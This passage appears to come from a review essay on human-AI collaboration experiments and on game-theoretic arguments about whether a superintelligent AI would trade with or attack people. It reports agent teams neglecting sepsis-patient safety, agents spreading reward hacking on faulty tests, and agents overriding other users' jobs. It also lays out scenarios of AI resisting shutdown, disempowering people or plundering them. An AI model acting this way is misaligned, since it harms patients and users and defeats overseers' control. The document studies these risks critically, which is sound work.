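Medicine has some of the best newer evidence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of a case. Graders marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Both groups scored higher than doctors did with ordinary reference sources. The AI alone scored higher still, at 90 percent in the abstract and 87 percent in the results section. However, its score came from only 30 answers and was not significantly different from the teams' scores, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors helped or hindered the AI.

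Transcripts from the trial also suggest that the AI did not follow an instruction to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, which would make its second opinion a weaker check on the doctor's.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, and showed about half of them suggestions from GPT-5. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. The suggestions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, but GPT-5 alone scored about 20 points higher than the clinicians who saw its suggestions.

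The clinicians' main problem was too much scepticism of GPT-5. In 178 answers, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Clinicians corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one clinician's answer went from right to wrong because of a wrong suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues report that accuracy in the AI group rose from 25 to 57 percent once clinicians saw the suggestions, but this overstates the benefit. The group without AI scored 37 percent, so clinicians who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers.

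*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants decided how much stock to order in a simulated business. A standard formula recommended an order, a language model adjusted the recommendation and explained why, and the participant made the final choice. These teams earned more than either the AI without a person or people with only the formula. Participants helped most when the AI misread the situation, for example by failing to detect a missing shipment.

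The division of work affected the score as much as the choice of partners did. When the AI placed the orders and participants could only offer guidance every four periods, the score fell to 0.464, slightly below the AI's score when working alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of team. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini separately answered questions on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception. A rule then chose between the person's answer and the model's, based on how confident each was.

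| Task | People without the AI | AI alone | Together | Synergy? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| General diagnosis | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% | No |
| Kidney diagnosis | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | No |
| Ordering stock (profit score) | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.534 | Yes |
| Mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | Barely |

All four teams show augmentation, but only the inventory team shows clear synergy. Even synergy doesn't guarantee anyone a job, because the added profit may not cover a salary. If the inventory score translated directly into profit, adding a person would raise profit by 11 percent over the AI alone, which would cover a manager's salary at a large warehouse but not at a corner shop.

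Augmentation is not guaranteed either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, although newer tools may give a different result. By contrast, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that teams using AI performed best. That experiment compared people with and without AI, so it is evidence of augmentation but cannot show synergy.

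### Why stronger AI makes synergy harder

A team can improve on the AI only where the AI is wrong and the person is right. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, that was true of 8.9 percent of questions. A rule that always picked the correct answer when either of them had it would have raised accuracy from 68.9 to 77.8 percent. The rule used in the experiment gained 0.4 percentage points, because the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

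The AI was wrong on 31.1 percent of the questions, so people had the right answer to about 29 percent of those it missed. Suppose a stronger model got only 5 percent wrong and people could still correct 29 percent of its mistakes. A perfect referee would then add:

0.05 × 0.29 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

The true figure would probably be lower, because the questions a stronger model still got wrong would tend to be harder for people too. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of the combined test because the AI already answered 98.3 percent of them correctly.

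Meanwhile, augmentation gets easier to show as AI improves, because someone who copies every answer from an excellent AI will look greatly improved. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people did not do significantly better than before.

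A forecasting contest showed the same lack of synergy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that averaging the best model's predictions about new business ventures with those of the best human expert was no better than using the model's alone. But the experimenters only combined finished forecasts, and people and AI might have done better if they had discussed the ventures.

A scenario should therefore not assume that a human-AI team will stay ahead because it was ahead in a trial. The models in these trials are already several versions old. Synergy is most likely to last in tasks where the person knows something the AI does not, such as a customer's unwritten preferences, because greater capability alone would not give the AI that knowledge.

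### A game with something to gain

Doctors and their AI share the goal of a correct diagnosis. Economists study conflicting interests with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version below, each cell lists the person's points, then the AI's.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
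| Person defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

In a single round, a player always does better by defecting. Defecting scores 37 points instead of 30 if the other player cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 17 points instead of the 30 each would get if both cooperated.

Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose the game has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, so it lasts five rounds on average. Suppose also that the other player will cooperate until betrayed and then defect for the rest of the game, a strategy called *grim trigger*. The expected totals are:

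Always cooperating: 30 × 5 = 150 points

Defecting from the start: 37 + (17 × 4) = 105 points

Cooperating is now the better choice, but only for a player who expects the other to cooperate too, and defecting is still best against a player who always defects. Talking beforehand could help by letting the players find out what to expect from each other.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested this with 234 people at two British universities between March and June 2026. Each person played seven games with the payoffs above. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. Depending on the group, they played in silence, chatted with the AI once before each game, or chatted before every round. Another group played against people and chatted before every round.

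| Partner | Communication | How often people cooperated |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

A single conversation was enough. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so later chats had little to repair.

Earlier experiments had found a "machine penalty", meaning that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person. Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty when people could talk. If anything, people cooperated more with the AI, although that difference was on the edge of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Nobody played against another person in silence, so the experiment cannot support their conclusion that communication made the penalty disappear, and there may have been no penalty in this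 setting even without communication.

The comparisons are also weakened because the people who chatted with the AI were at Lancaster, while those who played it in silence or played each other were at Birmingham. Differences between the two groups of students could explain some of the gaps, though probably not a rise of 35 points.

### Same cooperation, different strategies

People seemed to cooperate with the AI for different reasons than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategy best fitted each person's choices. The most common strategy against another person was *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It fitted 40 percent of people with a human partner and nobody who chatted with the AI before every round. The most common strategy against the AI was to always cooperate, which fitted 40 percent of people, compared with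 15 percent of those playing against a person.

Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves until somebody defects. Only about 16 percent of the rounds in the AI chat games came after a defection, so the data contain few chances to tell a player who always cooperates from one who was ready to retaliate.

When cooperation with the AI broke down, the person had defected first in 82 percent of cases after a single chat, 95 percent with repeated chat, and more than 99 percent with no chat. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat a cooperative AI than of how they would respond to a selfish one.

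Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises but carried out threats to punish only half the time. The result for threats mostly describes the AI's behavior. It covers 108 threats made by people and the AI in the games with repeated chat, but people made only about 14 threats in those games, so GPT-5.2 must have made nearly all the others. An AI that often doesn't carry out its threats is a pleasant partner in a laboratory, but people who learned this could exploit it.

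### When nobody can see who contributed

In larger groups, people often can't tell who is cooperating. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studies this with a public-goods game. Each of four players receives 100 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally among the players.

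If everyone contributes all their tokens, each player ends up with 150. But a player who keeps all their tokens while the others contribute everything gets 212.5. Each token put in the pot returns only 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it, so each player does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best when everyone contributes.

The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one computer program. Some groups were told that the fourth player was human, others that it was an AI. The label made no detectable difference to contributions, which started at about 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell over ten rounds in both cases. A statistical test ruled out an average difference of more than 5 tokens.

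This is weaker evidence of trust in AI than it appears. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had done. The program followed a fixed script and could not talk. It contributed everything every round in some groups and nothing in others, but this made no significant difference to what people gave. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would treat an AI they had caught taking from the pot without ever contributing. Nearly a fifth of participants also doubted what they had been told about their group, although leaving them out did not change the main result.

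People were also in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which a machine penalty did appear when participants believed that all their partners were machines. Punishment alone did not remove the penalty, but letting players both reward and punish one another did.

### Teams of agents in which nobody takes responsibility

AI agents increasingly work with one another, and an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

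No software could do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which makes the lowest possible average:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving lives. A single agent working on the whole task leaned towards safety, while teams of one manager and eight programmers tended to put more weight on cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With the older Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points.

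More capable models did not always have a larger gap, since Mythos Preview had the smallest on another task. But a good safety score for one agent is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else when others could deal with it. Each agent wrote its own part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole system was safe, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or explained it away. Developers usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but in these teams that meant no agent was looking after the patients.

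### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad habits from others in their group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on *reward hacking*, which means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that honest code failed. An agent could pass only by writing code that gamed the test, which the instructions forbade.

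When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating, because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat.

Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again when given a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39 percent against 32. Starting new conversations more often might therefore reduce repeated cheating.

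Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so the first 11 percent cannot all have been copying it. Some agents may have started cheating after seeing honest neighbours fail the faulty test, since seeing such failures raised cheating in another of the experiments.

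These results generalise only to a limited extent, because whether cheating spreads depends on the model and the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a real company.

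### Agents that serve different people

Vaid's agents all had the same task, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different person to serve and made the agents share something scarce. Researchers' agents competed for a computing budget, patients' agents for clinic appointments, programmers' agents for time to test their code before a deadline, and personal assistants for what went into a shared order or booking. For comparison, the study also had a single agent act for everyone.

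Separate agents produced worse results for the group than a single agent did in all four settings, even when they could talk to each other. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result in the computing task, compared with 64 percent for the single agent. The gap was smaller in the testing task, where separate agents achieved 81 percent and the single agent achieved 92 percent.

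As teams in the computing task grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging agents by total output would have rewarded them for overriding other people's wishes.

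That also complicates the comparison with a single agent. One agent that sees everyone's needs can rank them, but the people whose needs it ranks lowest may prefer an agent of their own. A company can impose a single coordinator on its staff, but rival firms, or people who don't trust one another, may never agree on one.

At the clinic, for four of the five models, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could, partly because all the agents could read the same patient notes. With Opus 5, teams without messaging succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for teams with it.

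### Which remedies worked

Researchers tested remedies for all of these failures. More communication alone did not reliably help, but clear priorities and the authority to act on them usually did.

| Problem | Remedies that worked | Remedies that did not reliably work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes responsibility for safety | An agent in charge of safety, plus a written safety specification | Group chat, agents reviewing one another's work |
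| Cheating spreads | Early warnings from honest agents | An AI reviewer that rejects the cheat but leaves it visible |
| Agents compete for shared resources | A team leader, explicit priorities, a requirement to read messages before committing | A message channel alone |

In the sepsis task, the safety lead could change any part of the program, including parts that other agents had written. A lead with this power, combined with the specification, brought teams back to about the level of safety that a single agent chose. The specification alone helped only modestly, and teams remained less safe than a single agent even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

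It is better to warn agents against cheating before the first cheat is accepted than to correct the record afterwards. With no warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One message naming the faulty test and the rule cut that to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Paliskara and colleagues found that the best remedy for agents with different users depended on the setting. In the computing task, a leader told to rank jobs by value lifted teams of four and eight above the single agent, but not teams of sixteen. In the testing task, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one if everyone knew the order of priority. At the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent when the agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller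 and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent reached 84 percent, but without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better.

These remedies resemble ordinary management, and they worked because the agents accepted the rules. A leader could tell agents which jobs to drop, and no agent had anything of its own to lose by obeying.

### Stakes too low to tempt anyone

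The games between people and AI have the same limitation. GPT-5.2 could not spend its points. It cooperated because of its training and instructions, so its good behaviour is evidence that training can produce a cooperative partner, but not that the AI found cooperation profitable or would keep cooperating if it had goals the points could help it achieve.

The people had little at stake either. Each point was worth 8 pence, and only one of the seven games counted for payment. Betraying a cooperative partner gained a player 7 points, or 56 pence if that game counted. Nobody could lose their savings, and the AI could take only what the rules offered.

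In the experiment, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner was worth 150 points, while a player who defected could still expect 68 points from the later rounds. Defecting was therefore the better choice only if the first betrayal earned more than 82 points, and it earned 37. An AI that could take control of a data centre or a country's electricity supply might gain far more than the equivalent of 82 points by defecting. It might also be able to stop people from retaliating, which would remove the later rounds that made cooperation worthwhile.

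## Judging whether an AI with its own goals would trade with people

Salib and Goldstein (2026) and the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argue that an AI might leave people alone even if it cared nothing about them and had a great deal to gain by betraying them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, Salib and Goldstein look for legal rights that would make peace more profitable than war. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson asks what would restrain an AI too strong for any court to punish. Both arguments depend on the AI wanting something that people can supply, but not on its being aligned.

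### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that has goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and might win a fight against them but isn't sure to. Under today's law, the company that made such an AI owns it. The company has good reason to replace it, because an AI that shares 80 percent of its owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 percent. The AI has good reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals after being switched off or retrained.

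In the game, people attack by shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering people. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, then people's.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. Attacking is therefore the AI's dominant strategy, since it gets more that way whatever people do. The same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000.

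This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with much higher stakes. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order follows from assuming that a winner can seize the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some resources, and that striking first is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, including one in which each side would keep the peace if it trusted the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so the model doesn't show that war is the likely default.

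Threatening the AI with punishment would not help in this game, because it already expects people to shut it down and a court could not threaten anything worse.

### Why a right not to be shut down is not enough

The obvious remedy is to forbid companies from deleting an AI or changing its goals. They could still make it work almost entirely for them. Salib and Goldstein represent this right by changing the game as follows:

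| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People still do better by exploiting the AI, whatever it does. But an exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. This peace depends on the exploitation, because if people stopped exploiting the AI, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

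The peace also depends on a narrow range of payoffs. Compared with the original game, the right moves 1,500 units from people to the AI. If it moved 1,000 or less, the AI would attack. If it moved 2,000 or more, people would no longer gain from exploitation. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the upper limit would fall to 999, so no version of the right could work.

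Even with favourable numbers, the AI might not believe the promise. Everything the right gives the AI comes from people, so they are always tempted to take it back. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win.

### How contracts could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose three other rights, which corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. These rights allow exchanges that leave both sides better off, so people have less reason to withdraw them.

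In an ordinary sale, for example, the buyer and seller each gain 3 units if both keep their word. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither dares to deal. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both keep their word.

People and AI couldn't use a contract to rule out war, because the winner would leave no one able to sue it. They could make small contracts that courts can enforce, such as an agreement to exchange a new vaccine for computing time. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that people couldn't simply wreck its property or threaten to.

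At 3 units per exchange, each side has earned 5,001 units after 1,667 exchanges, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack. War would end the trade, so both sides would lose the income from it.

The count of 1,667 doesn't account for the possibility that later gains are worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just require more exchanges, but whether more exchanges would be enough depends on how often they happen. If both sides discount the future by 5 percent a year and trade once a day, all future trade is worth about 21,900 units today, far more than an attack. If they trade only once a year, it is worth about 60, and adding more years would never make it worth as much as an attack. Past earnings don't deter an attack if the attacker can keep them, because it then loses only the trade still to come.

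Trust also remains a problem. Once trade is worth more than 5,000, attacking is no longer the best choice against a peaceful partner, but it is still the best choice against one about to attack. Peace and war are therefore both equilibria, situations in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone takes part.

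The more trade is worth, the less trust each side needs. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, an AI must be more than 99.9 percent sure that people won't attack to choose peace. The threshold falls to 50 percent at 6,000 and 10 percent at 14,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still dominate the AI. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

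### Whether trade prevents war among people

There is some evidence that trade makes people less willing to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review, studies linking trade between countries with peace outnumbered studies finding the opposite by about two to one.

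The experiment is the strongest of these, since neighbours may trade more because they are at peace, rather than being at peace because they trade. None of the evidence involves a party that could replace its trading partner with machines. Trade also didn't stop Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914, and Salib and Goldstein themselves list the First World War as a possible case of attacking a rival before it grows too strong.

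### When rights would not keep the peace

The most serious limit on trade that Salib and Goldstein describe is that an AI might need nothing from people. It might buy land or minerals for a while, but once it had them, people would have only their labor left to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage in some tasks for a long time. In their example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers pays people to maintain its servers so that it can use its compute for the search.

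Trade with people would benefit an AI only if its scarcest resource is one that people don't need. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, but one short of energy would do the work itself if it used less energy than a person. It would also have a reason to take the power supply and let people starve.

The size of the AI's own gain also matters more than the model suggests. In the model, both sides earn 3 units per exchange, but people's gains do not deter the AI from attacking. If the AI earned only 0.3 units from one exchange a day, future trade would be worth about 2,190 units to it at the same 5 percent discount rate. It would then do better by attacking, even if people gained 300 units from each exchange.

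An AI might also become so strong that it would lose almost nothing by going to war. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. Each side could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5 percent, it could expect about 90 percent from fighting and people about 5 percent. Both sides could still agree on peace, but people would get no more than about a tenth of the total.

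The rights could even help an AI reach that position, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose rights to privacy, unsupervised copying and self-improvement. They would also attach duties to the AI's rights, such as disclosing how it uses its compute. The law could fine an AI once it owned property.

They conclude that the rights would probably reduce danger overall, because without them such an AI would attack anyway. That follows if the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. But if the two sides might have stayed at peace without the rights, making the AI richer could add more danger than it removed.

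*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and of the compute it needs to exist. This would remove much of its reason to fear people. But a court couldn't punish the AI by taking that compute, which may be the penalty it most wants to avoid.

In an online discussion of the original proposal, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that this depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. Their answer helps explain whether AIs would keep trading with people, but AIs could still come to own nearly everything by saving more than people do.

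Goldstein (2025) is less hopeful in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which argues that peace agreements with AI would be especially prone to failure. People may misjudge how strong an AI is because its abilities are hard to measure and its workings are hard to interpret. A sudden jump in its abilities could also make an existing agreement worthless to it. Both problems would make it hard to build the trust that the stag hunt requires.

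### Sanctions against a thieving AI

Thompson starts with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best people) that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper if nobody punishes it.

In the first of Thompson's four cases, people can still punish the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity. Whether they would do so depends on one inequality:

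Cost to people of punishing the AI < harm to people from letting it steal

If people would lose 10 units from the theft and 6 from punishing it, their threat to punish it is believable. The AI then buys the zinc instead, provided the punishment would leave it worse off than paying. If people would lose 15 units from punishing the theft, they would put up with it, so the AI steals.

An AI could exploit this by keeping each theft small. A hundred thefts of 10 units would take 1,000 units from people, although no single theft was worth punishing. People could deter later thefts by punishing the first, but Thompson's game has only one theft. Punishment could also become more harmful to people without any hostile act by the AI. Once an AI runs hospitals and power grids, switching it off could do more damage than the theft.

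### Escape to rivals and the patient monopolist

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. If it steals everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory. The AI may therefore prefer to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. It does so if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by taking everything now, s is what it can take in each later period after people have left, and T is what it gets in each period from skimming. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the AI gives to a payoff one period away, so at 0.9 it values 100 units next period as much as 90 now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.67.

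People must have somewhere better to go, and Thompson assumes that the rival would take less. They must also be able to move their production, which may be possible for a software company but not for a zinc mine.

In the third case, people can't escape, perhaps because the rivals have colluded. The same inequality now determines whether the AI taxes people or plunders them. Plunder reduces later takings because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to produce. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator has an interest in the country's prosperity because his revenue comes from it. With the numbers above, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxation at 400 units and plunder at 190, so it taxes. If the factor is 0.5, taxation is worth 80 and plunder 110, so it plunders.

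Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and never has to die. But it may outlive its need for people. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance each period that robots take over zinc production and the AI stops valuing human output. Even an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would then discount future income from people by a factor of 0.57 (0.95 × 0.6), and plunder would be the better choice. A patient AI may also be more willing to invest in those robots.

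Some safety researchers want AI to care only about the near future, so that it has less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire by encouraging the AI to plunder rather than trade. The warning applies to an AI that is already too strong to punish, but the researchers aim to stop it from getting that strong.

### Payment before the goods exist

In the last case, Thompson concludes that an AI with no long-term stake in people will still trade with them if it is patient. In the model, the AI has no long-term stake because it makes only one deal with people, so it has no future dealings to protect. It needs patience because that deal has two stages, and it must be willing to wait from one to the next.

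People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. They therefore make only enough to live on and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI accepts if:

β × value of the trade ≥ value of ignoring people

Here β is the weight the AI gives to goods that arrive in the second stage. If the trade is worth 30 and the AI could get 24 by using its time elsewhere, it will trade only if β is at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, and they live at subsistence.

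Thompson adapts this case from research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The underlying point is sound, since nobody can steal zinc that nobody has mined. But the result depends on several further assumptions:

- **People keep their promise.** In the model, people who take the payment and produce nothing don't save the cost of production. If making the zinc cost them 8 units and the AI could seize only 3 afterwards, they would gain by cheating. An AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay.
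- **The AI can't force people to work.** If it could threaten them, refusing to produce would give them much less protection.
- **The AI can't take its payment back.** The game ends on delivery. In reality, the AI could seize a payment in machines once it had the zinc, though it couldn't make people forget a vaccine formula.
- **Robbing poor people isn't worth the trouble.** In the cases with rivals and a monopolist, the AI gains more by robbing people who have cut their output than by trading. Here Thompson reverses that order. Without the reversal, the AI would rob them even at subsistence.

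### Why avoiding plunder is a weak result

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, total confiscation, is the AI's best choice only if people can't impose credible sanctions, people have no escape, and the AI is short-sighted.

The three conditions may have a common cause, which could make them more likely to hold together than if they were independent. If each had an independent 50 percent chance, all three would hold 12.5 percent of the time. But an AI strong enough to ignore sanctions might also be strong enough to defeat its rivals and trap people, so the first two conditions could easily occur together.

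The other outcomes can still be very bad:

| Case | If the restraint works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The AI pays for what it takes | It steals, and people bear the loss |
| Rival AIs | It takes part of people's output and pays nothing | It takes everything, and people flee to a rival that takes less |
| Monopolist | It taxes people and gives nothing in return | It takes everything, then whatever people still produce |
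| Single deal | It pays in advance | It ignores people, who live at subsistence |

The AI trades only in the first and last cases. With rivals or a monopolist, people lose output and get nothing in return, even when the restraint works. Thompson says people's welfare gets worse from one case to the next, but the payoffs don't follow that order. People get their highest payoff in the last case, supposedly the worst, if they are paid in advance, whereas those who pay the monopolist's tax make a loss.

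Suppose a monopolist AI taxes people's output to maximize its revenue. People produce 100 units without a tax, and output falls by 1 unit for each percentage point of tax. The AI's revenue is highest at a rate of 50 percent. Output then falls to 50 units, of which the AI takes 25 and people keep 25, a quarter of what they had before.

People would fare worse if the tax discouraged them less from working. Suppose output fell more slowly as the tax rose, following 100 × (1 − tax rate)^0.25. The AI would then choose a rate of 80 percent. People would keep only about 13 units, which is more than total plunder would leave them but 87 percent less than their untaxed income.

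Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient AI would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them, and would avoid cruelty that reduced their output. But self-interest would not stop it from being cruel when cruelty was profitable, or give it a reason to protect people too old or ill to produce anything.

Even these modest protections disappear if the AI doesn't want human output. A patient, self-sufficient AI might still cause the worst outcome, for example by destroying people's farmland while building solar farms. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to do less damage, because greater harm would give them more reason to pay. But they would need to offer something the AI wanted, and this AI has no use for their resources.

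### Would AI buy anything from people?

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, examine when people and AI would buy from each other. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among traders, who can buy from others or produce for themselves. Each trader divides its spending to get the most value per period in the long run.

With one person and one AI, trade requires each to get at least twice as much value per dollar from the other as from its own production. If each spends everything on the other, each holds half of the money on average. If the AI stopped buying while the person kept buying, the AI would eventually hold all the money and could spend it on its own products. Buying from the person is therefore worthwhile for the AI only if the better value makes up for having half as much to spend.

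If the AI gets only 1.5 times as much value from the person's products as from its own, the two don't trade, even if the person gets ten times as much from the AI's products as from their own. When both value the other's products enough to trade, refusing to trade is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by buying from someone who never buys back.

In another example, a trader can buy from one supplier that offers 9.8 units of value per dollar or from a second that offers 1 unit. Buying from the second is slightly better for the trader because that supplier spends half its money with the trader, while the first spends only 1 percent. The trader ends up with about 27 percent of all the money if it buys only from the second supplier, compared with less than 3 percent if it buys from the first.

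Cai and colleagues then add a second person and a second AI. If the AIs offer every buyer better value than the people do, the two groups never trade, because the AIs have no reason to buy from people, and people who bought from the AIs would eventually run out of money. People can still trade with each other, so they are no worse off in this model. But the model doesn't include war, and in Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI that gained nothing from people would go back to attacking.

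The main weakness of this result is the assumption that a dollar always buys the same value from a given seller. In a real market, people who sold nothing would cut their prices until some AI found their work worth buying, which is how comparative advantage normally leads to trade. The model also leaves out impatience. A buyer that cared only about the present would buy whenever the other side offered better value, without waiting for it to double.

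The no-trade result exposes a gap in both arguments for peace, even though it is not a forecast. Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, rely on comparative advantage to explain why a superior AI would want human work, but comparative advantage doesn't set a minimum value for that work. A scenario in which trade keeps the peace needs to specify what the AI buys from people, what it would lose without those goods or services, and how soon it could produce them itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a partnership good for both sides becomes unstable once AI is far more capable than people.

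## Testing whether trade stays good for people as AI grows stronger

An AI could keep trading with people and still leave them worse off than they were before AI existed. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni works out when this would happen. Salib and Goldstein asked whether people and AI would fight, whereas Mohseni assumes that they reach a peaceful deal and compares how people fare under it with how they fared before AI.

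### Why a deal can make people poorer

Neither side in a bargain accepts less than its disagreement point, which is what it would get if they made no deal, but that may be well below what it had before the two sides met.

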